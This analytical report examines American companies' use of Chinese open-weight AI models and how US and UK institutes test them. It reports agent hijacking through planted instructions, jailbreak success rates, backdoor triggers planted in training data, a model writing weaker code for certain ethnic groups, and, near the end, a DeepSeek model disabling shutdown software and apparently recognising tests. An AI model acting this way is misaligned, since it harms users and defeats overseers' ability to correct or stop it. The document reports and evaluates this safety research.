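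According to Uren, DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files with cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If it matches the one the developer published, DoorDash has the developer's file and not an altered copy. Secure formats help prevent a model file from running malicious code when someone loads it. Neither measure can detect behaviour that the developer trained into the weights.

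Distrusting the model's actions is more useful against that risk. If other software has to approve whatever the model proposes, it can stop a harmful action even when no one knows whether sabotage or a mistake caused it. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that companies always ignore security in pursuit of lower costs. DoorDash's account is evidence against that claim, though it comes from the company itself and does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

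### How a base model disappears behind a product name

Anysphere took Kimi K2.5, trained it further for programming and released the result as Composer 2. According to the committees, the public learned of the base model only because an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite Anysphere's technical report and press coverage as evidence that Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5. A customer using Composer 2 had little reason to look up tests of Kimi or to ask how Anysphere had changed it.

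A company can easily build on a model without saying where it came from, because the product needs only the weights. The original developer's name, licence and safety notes are usually in separate files, which the company can leave out when it packages the model for customers. The chairmen write in their foreword that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

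An outsider can try to trace a model's origins by comparing its weights, or the way it splits text into tokens, with those of another model. Both methods work best when the company publishes its files. Customers of a closed product have to look for clues in its answers, and further training changes those clues. Distillation makes them even less reliable, because a model trained on another's answers can sound like it without sharing any of its weights. Two models may also resemble each other because their developers used similar training data.

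Provenance is therefore easiest to establish at the start, when the company training the model knows exactly which files it used. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" to pass this information to buyers, and the Trump administration is considering compulsory public disclosure. With such a record, a tester would know which known faults to look for, but Composer 2, like Harvey's Tenet, would still need its own test.

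Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, which cites CNBC. Cursor did not point to a fault in Kimi. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi, because it is developing its own Grok models with Cursor's help. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that neither company immediately answered its questions. A new base model would remove the Chinese supplier, but customers would need to repeat any safety tests they had done on Composer 2.

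### Whether ordinary evaluations miss hidden behaviour

Uren calls the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect. This criticism is fair, but a specific experimental result supports their concern. The security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote more vulnerable code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs, as Lohn (2026) noted in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

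A standard coding test would miss this because few of its prompts involve a Tibetan customer. Testers who know what to look for can check for it simply by giving a model the same programming tasks many times, with and without the political detail, and counting the security flaws in each set of answers. A company that holds the weights can do this privately and repeat it after every round of training.

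The difference in code quality has at least two possible explanations. A developer could have trained the model to sabotage certain users, or training it to avoid forbidden subjects could have made its work worse whenever those subjects came up. The customer gets insecure code either way, but the second explanation seems more likely because Chinese developers have to control political content and this explanation doesn't assume a plan to attack anyone.

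Lohn also cites American studies in which researchers used just 250 documents to plant triggers in models. A trigger is a word or phrase that makes an otherwise normal model behave differently. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of tests without finding it, so these studies support the claim that ordinary evaluations can miss deliberate tampering. They do not show that a Chinese developer has planted a trigger in a released model. American models are vulnerable too, because someone could plant documents in their training data. Lohn says leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the company's product, so American developers also have reasons to influence other models covertly.

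Public government testing does not settle whether a copy of a DeepSeek model on an American server contains a trigger. CAISI reported security and censorship shortcomings in DeepSeek models, according to NIST, but those are only the problems its evaluation detected. The committees also found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. The tender shows that the army considers the model useful, but it is not evidence either way about a trigger.

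The remaining case for a hidden danger in the models that American companies use is an inference from what is technically possible and from Beijing's influence over developers. Testing for such a danger is reasonable. But, as Yeni Şafak points out, the report did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or an unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information. CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek is also no substitute for testing Airbnb's customised Qwen models or Composer 2. The public evidence therefore does not prove that these products contain Moolenaar's "hidden vulnerabilities", and the classified annex may or may not add to that evidence.

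### The case for using Chinese weights

The committees accept the main privacy argument for these arrangements, which is that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models in the United States, according to IANS. Moolenaar told Reuters that other risks remain even on a company's own infrastructure. That is true of the model's behaviour, but it weakens the case for treating every use of a Chinese model as a data leak.

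Open weights also make some kinds of testing easier than they are with closed models. A company can keep using the exact version it tested, whereas an API provider can change the model behind the API. Independent researchers can repeat each other's experiments on the same file and study the model's internal workings, but they can't rule out a hidden trigger by reading the weights. Testing also requires skilled staff, an added expense for a company that may have chosen the model to save money.

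Companies also like open-weight models because they can customise them. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". In an open letter in August, Microsoft (2026) argued for an American open-weight ecosystem, citing access, competition and control over the technology. Microsoft sells cloud services to companies that run AI, so it would benefit if more companies did. Its argument about control applies equally to a downloaded Chinese model.

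In September, Reuters reported that a US federal website was also using a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The Chinese embassy in Washington opposes what it calls the politicisation of trade and technology, and has promised to protect Chinese companies' rights.

### GPTunneL and Z.ai

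GPTunneL, a Russian AI platform, has discussed becoming the official Russian distributor of models from Z.ai. According to CNews' *GPTunneL обсуждает партнерство с китайским разработчиком ИИ-моделей Z.AI*, the companies had already agreed to add Z.ai's GLM models to the platform and test them in Russian business settings. GPTunneL would also receive engineering support and early access to updates. These details come from GPTunneL's representatives.

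The company planned to test:

- Russian language and Cyrillic text;
- the stability of answers;
- cost;
- speed;
- coding quality;
- suitability for business processes and AI agents.

GPTunneL's published list did not include harmful behaviour. The stability test might not catch it, since a model can give the same dangerous answer every time. GPTunneL may run safety tests that it didn't mention, but its published plan is to check whether the product is good value.

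In early results, GPTunneL found that GLM performed about 10 percent worse in agent tasks but cut the budget by up to 60 percent. A business could reasonably accept that trade for routine work, but the figures do not measure whether the agents obeyed malicious instructions or took unauthorised actions. DoorDash's rule of treating a model's proposed actions as untrusted addresses these risks more directly than anything on GPTunneL's list.

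GPTunneL plans to send feedback to Z.ai's engineers so that they can adapt the models to local needs. This would give it an advantage over Airbnb and DoorDash, neither of which has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, because it could also report dangerous behaviour, which Z.ai could then fix for other customers too. However, GPTunneL has described the feedback only in terms of local business use. It expects early demand from telecom operators, industry and education. A school that relied on its recommendation would know which tasks GLM handles well in Russian, but would still have to find out how it responds when a pupil asks for something dangerous.

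## Government tests of Chinese models after release

Most public evidence about how Chinese models handle dangerous requests comes from CAISI. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published five assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the last jointly with UK AISI. Each appeared after the model's release, and CAISI has not described any as arranged with the developer.

The centre has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*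 (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the order.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's duties, which include making voluntary testing agreements with developers and assessing "adversary" systems, including for backdoors. As far as is publicly known, CAISI has tested Chinese models only as part of its assessments of "adversary" systems.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

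The series began on 30 September 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the capability gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model.

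The safety gaps were much larger. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

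A ratio such as "12 times" does not show how often the safer model fails. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives the rates for one hijacking test, in which R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the American models. An operator whose agent reads customers' emails could not safely ignore either rate.

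CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were still fairly low. TechRepublic reports that on one dataset, V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran downloaded weights for these tests, so the results describe the model a self-hosting company would get, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app.

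### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next two assessments were narrower. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its assessment of the model on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable model from China at the time of release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 40 percent of the tasks on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, the same share as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. Kimi did slightly better than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

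The published results cover censorship but not hijacking or jailbreaks. The amount of censorship depended heavily on the language. Kimi's answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so a company that tested only in English would miss most of the problem. CAISI noted that the model had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss. Downloads were a poor guide to the influence of the Kimi series, since Cursor later built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

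CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

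### How CAISI turns scores into a gap in months

CAISI adapted its method from school testing. Item response theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version, the chance *p* that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ depends only on the difference between them:

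p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports a model's ability in points. If one model scores D points more than another, its odds of solving any given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 10^(D/400) times the other's.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of about 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The gap makes less difference on very hard or very easy tasks, raising a 10 percent chance of success to 26 percent and a 90 percent chance to 97 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by about 14 and raises a 50 percent chance to 93 percent.

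CAISI expresses the gap in months by comparing the Chinese model with earlier American ones. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, so that the more capable model has the better chance on every task. V4 Pro fits this assumption badly, because it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks in the assessment despite being 199 points behind overall. The eight-month lag is therefore an average of near-parity in mathematics and a much longer lag in work such as programming and cyber attacks. A company that wants a model for one kind of task would learn more from the separate scores.

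### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 received the broadest of the 2026 tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed safety results. It rates the model as equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall capability, and to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber capability.

| What CAISI tested | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| Agent hijacking with publicly known attacks | No attack succeeded |
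| Agent hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less well than closed American ones |
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 10 long tasks that involved building cyber exploits | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |

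The third and fourth rows show that GLM-5.2 usually refuses requests that state a malicious purpose, but helps when similar work is presented as a technical task. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyber attacks. Its willingness to help with technical tasks is also useful to defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in of summer 2026.

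The hijacking result is a real improvement on DeepSeek's in 2025, but the two are not directly comparable because CAISI's tests had changed. It also shows that Chinese and open-weight models are not inherently poor at resisting hijacking.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test had two main parts.

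The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. Leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

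In the second part, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

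UK AISI and CAISI inferred from this one success in ten attempts that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The result establishes that the model can do this, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

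### When the results appeared

| Model | Launch | Test | Publication | Delay after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | Dates not stated | 30 September 2025 | About eight months for R1, six weeks for V3.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most |
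| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Completed 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.2 nine days after testing ended, going by the dates it gives (CAISI, 2026). By then, anyone had been able to download the weights for a month.

Kimi K3 is the exception among the five because its result appeared after the launch but before the planned release of the weights. Moonshot still had sole control of the model when the two governments reported that its safeguards allowed exploit development, so it could have delayed the release or changed the model. It published the weights soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and there is no public sign that the test affected its plans.

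In mid-November 2026, NIST's list of AI news included no later CAISI test of a Chinese model. By then Moonshot had announced a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights due by 4 November. Moonshot says it reduced the new model's hacking ability, but nobody had independently verified its figures when The Indian Express published *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. CAISI may have tested the model without publishing the results, and its public mandate covers only unclassified evaluations.

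### What the testers lacked

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 without access to its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selected set of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models, which are based on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. They ran no tests of biology or agent hijacking.

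Testers need much less from a developer once it has made a model's weights public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it could use private test questions without sending them to Z.ai. For the capability tests of closed American models, CAISI used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, and CAISI presumably needed the developers' help to use them.

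Even with access to a model's weights, a tester working without the developer's help may underestimate what the model can do. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Z.ai had published this prompt, but a developer may have other advice that it shares only with partners. Underestimates matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where they can make a model seem safer than it is.

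CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service or copies of GLM-5.2 on other companies' clouds, and it warns that those could give different results, especially on safeguards. Its findings apply only to unmodified copies that companies host themselves, which is one of the four routes by which a model reaches a company. A test arranged with Z.ai could have covered the filters on its service, and could have taken place early enough for Z.ai to retrain the model before anyone downloaded it.

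### Why a safeguard score says little about a self-hosted model

CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are trained into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which are separate software around the model. A tendency to refuse certain requests is a model-level safeguard, while a filter that blocks answers about weapons is a system-level one. A self-hosted model comes with only model-level safeguards, so CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without extra filters, but tested the American ones with whatever filters their public versions have. This is a fair comparison of what customers receive, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are worse at training models to refuse.

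Someone who holds the weights can also remove most of a model's trained refusals, which the House committees estimate costs only a few thousand dollars. CAISI tested no models altered this way. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily a model can be misused, because it tested only misuse through prompts. A high refusal rate therefore gives almost no protection against a determined criminal who has a copy of the weights.

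The score can also overstate the risk, because a deployer that adds its own protections, as DoorDash does, may run a system much safer than the model alone. Further training for a particular business can unintentionally weaken or strengthen the model's refusals.

Hijacking scores are more useful to an honest deployer, because the attacker in these tests is an outsider and the deployer has no reason to remove whatever resistance the model has. CAISI's result is somewhat reassuring for a company running an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2. But attacks tailored to the model worked better than publicly known ones, so the company still needs to limit what its agents can do.

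### UK AISI's estimate of the cyber gap

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, UK AISI estimates that recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The estimate rests on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

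UK AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before it, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. The institute also tested both models on a simulated corporate network that it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The headline range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which was more than seven months behind on long attacks.

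If closed models reach a dangerous level first, the gap gives companies time to use them to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have similar tools without safeguards. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The institute also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

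Lower prices also reduce the protection that the gap offers. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. More attempts help with a model that succeeds occasionally, such as Kimi K3, but not with one that always gets stuck at the same step.

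### Objections to CAISI's methods

The finding on V4 Pro depends heavily on tests that CAISI keeps private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. PortBench is private, and so is the dataset that supplied all of V4 Pro's results in abstract reasoning, one of five equally weighted domains in the overall score. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no abstract-reasoning results, so its six-month gap and V4 Pro's eight-month gap come from somewhat different sets of tests.

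Evaluators keep some tests secret because a model can do well on a public test if its training included the questions. An executive at Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells evaluations, but the problem is real, and DeepSeek's better performance on the benchmarks it chose fits the pattern. CAISI says it chose its own benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

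The two institutes' separate tests of GLM-5.2 provide better evidence. CAISI and UK AISI used largely different cyber tasks, and both rated the model level with Opus 4.6, so a badly chosen private benchmark at one institute would not explain the result. However, the institutes cooperate closely, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than confirmation by a sceptic.

The choice of comparison models is harder to defend in the Kimi K3 test. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models behind the 76.2 percent average were unnamed. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, the best American score on the same benchmark was 57.2 percent, so the unnamed models were probably newer or the setup had changed. GLM-5.2's own score also rose from 21.4 to about 24 percent. The ranking looks secure with gaps this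 large, but a buyer cannot tell whether it could buy the American models in the average, and it could not buy them in the form tested, with their system-level safeguards off.

CAISI's language in 2025 damaged its credibility as a neutral tester. The announcement quoted Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". It also credited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had ordered the evaluation. The report called Chinese models "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, 2025). CAISI's duties include ensuring American dominance of international standards, so a Malaysian or Egyptian official could reasonably suspect that it has an interest in the result.

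But the political language does not make the measurements wrong, and the later assessments are much more restrained and include findings that help Chinese companies. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less money, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An institute that only wanted to discourage buyers would have had little reason to publish the favorable results.

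### What other testers found

Independent estimates of the overall gap are mostly close to CAISI's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the research group Epoch AI put Z.ai's later GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The article also cites a Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open-weight models in September. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, and at least four.

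In autumn 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 percent on LiveBench, a public benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The Bloomberg finding and CAISI's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a few points between high scores can conceal a large difference on harder tasks, as in V4 Pro's mathematics results. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead. CAISI agrees about open-weight models and disagrees mainly about the most advanced closed models.

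Evidence on safeguards is more limited. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, used a simple jailbreak to get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These trials were informal and gave no success rates, but they support CAISI's finding on DeepSeek and extend it to DeepSeek's own website, which CAISI did not test.

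The government safety institutes of Singapore, Japan and South Korea do not appear to have published comparable results on these models, though they may have tested them privately. In China, the state-linked institute CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The most detailed independent safety testing comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members are from Tsinghua University. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several safety tests. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when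 it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

Fangcun judged that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. This assessment is more favourable than CAISI's in 2025, but it covers a newer model and mostly different behaviour. Fangcun tested whether an agent would exceed its instructions or evade oversight, whereas CAISI tested whether outsiders could misuse or hijack it. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so Fangcun cautioned that it might behave differently in normal use.

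## What Chinese developers publish and promise about safety

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that nine leading Chinese developers had published safety-test results for only 3.6 percent of their models. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express gives the main figures for these releases.

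| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result available only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Remainder, which press accounts do not explain | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 probably came with some statement about safety that was too general to count as a result.

### How the count works

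The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched the developers' model cards (short documents describing a model), launch notes and technical reports. A document counted if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model's harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Arab48 (2026) explains in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* that a company's general claim that it had tested a model did not count. The researchers also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and variants.

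This last rule lowers the percentage considerably. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes, each in a basic and an instruction-following version, and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest instruction-following model, that counts as one result for 16 releases, or about 6 percent. Counting by model family would give 100 percent. A company with many small variants will tend to score worse than one with a few large models. SemiAnalysis itself warns against using the figures to rank companies.

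Other choices about what to count affect the share less. Leaving out the 116 research models would raise it only to 4.2 percent, even if none of them had a result. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, when few developers anywhere published safety results for language models.

Counting variants separately is still useful because a small version of a model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the large one, and a company that runs the small version needs a result for that version. The 3.6 percent figure is a reasonable guide to how often a buyer will find a public result for the exact model it downloaded, but a poor guide to how often Chinese developers test their most important models.

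SemiAnalysis also reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control (an AI system acting in ways that people cannot stop or correct). This finding does not depend on how SemiAnalysis counts variants, because a single full report on one flagship model would have disproved it.

The count measures publication, not testing, as Baptista states in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. It also has no figures for American developers, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable count of Western releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. But Google and Meta also release open models in several sizes, so the same rule would lower their percentages too.

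Some Western disclosures would probably also fall short of the standard. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions tests of whether the model could help plan an attack with especially dangerous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the card doesn't give the method or scope of these tests. On its own, the passage is closer to a claim that Meta tested the model than to a report of results.

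### Tests that leave no public result

According to ChinAI, the state-linked institute CAICT tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families in July 2025 and sorted them by level of risk, but published most of the results without naming the models. A company choosing between two of these models would therefore learn little about which one is riskier.

CAICT may publish more in future. For its 2026 round, it invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the version of the benchmark CAICT released on 10 February 2026 added what it calls frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

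Chinese laboratories also have less reason to publish than American ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes laboratories that treat safety largely as compliance. A company with that attitude will prepare its evidence for the regulator and may see no benefit in giving it to foreign customers. Some of the laboratories also said that American limits on chip exports leave them with less computing power for testing. This is plausible, because thorough tests of an AI agent require many long runs, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that want the limits lifted. A shortage of computing power also doesn't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests it has already run.

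### Promises made in Seoul, China and Brussels

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit are the main international promise. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework that sets the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explains what the company will do if a model reaches one. The frameworks typically call for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards, and set conditions for halting work, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

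The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. METR's collection includes policies from Naver and G42, so companies outside the United States and Europe could keep the commitments. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories, which include Z.ai, had fulfilled them, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

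In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body linked to CAICT, organised a set of Chinese safety commitments that largely mirror the international ones. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. The organisers reissued the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was missing from this second round, and AI Frontiers does not give a reason. Thirteen Chinese companies have since signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents.

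The July 2025 commitments were made under the auspices of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes but resembles them only to a limited extent. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. In mid-2025 it did not appear set up to test models itself. It could help arrange talks between a foreign safety institute and a Chinese laboratory, but it would probably have to ask a member institution to do any testing.

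The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more detailed than either set of commitments. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025. Meta was not on it either, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

American promises have also become weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Lingua Sinica says that many frontier companies have abandoned the promises they made at international summits. It is therefore unfair to judge Chinese companies against an ideal that their American rivals also fail to meet.

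Outsiders could still see what Anthropic had given up because its earlier policy was public. If DeepSeek or Alibaba had quietly lowered an internal threshold in the same month, outsiders would have had no published policy to compare it with. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found at the end of 2025 that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that all three received grades in the D range. No company scored above the C range, and the reviewers praised some Chinese practices required by binding rules.

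These grades, like the SemiAnalysis count, rely heavily on public documents, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would do badly on both. The grades therefore don't independently confirm the count. The differences between companies are not simply national either. The same edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits both Z.ai and the American company xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk, and concludes that even the strongest companies lack adequate safeguards and independent oversight.

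### What individual developers disclose

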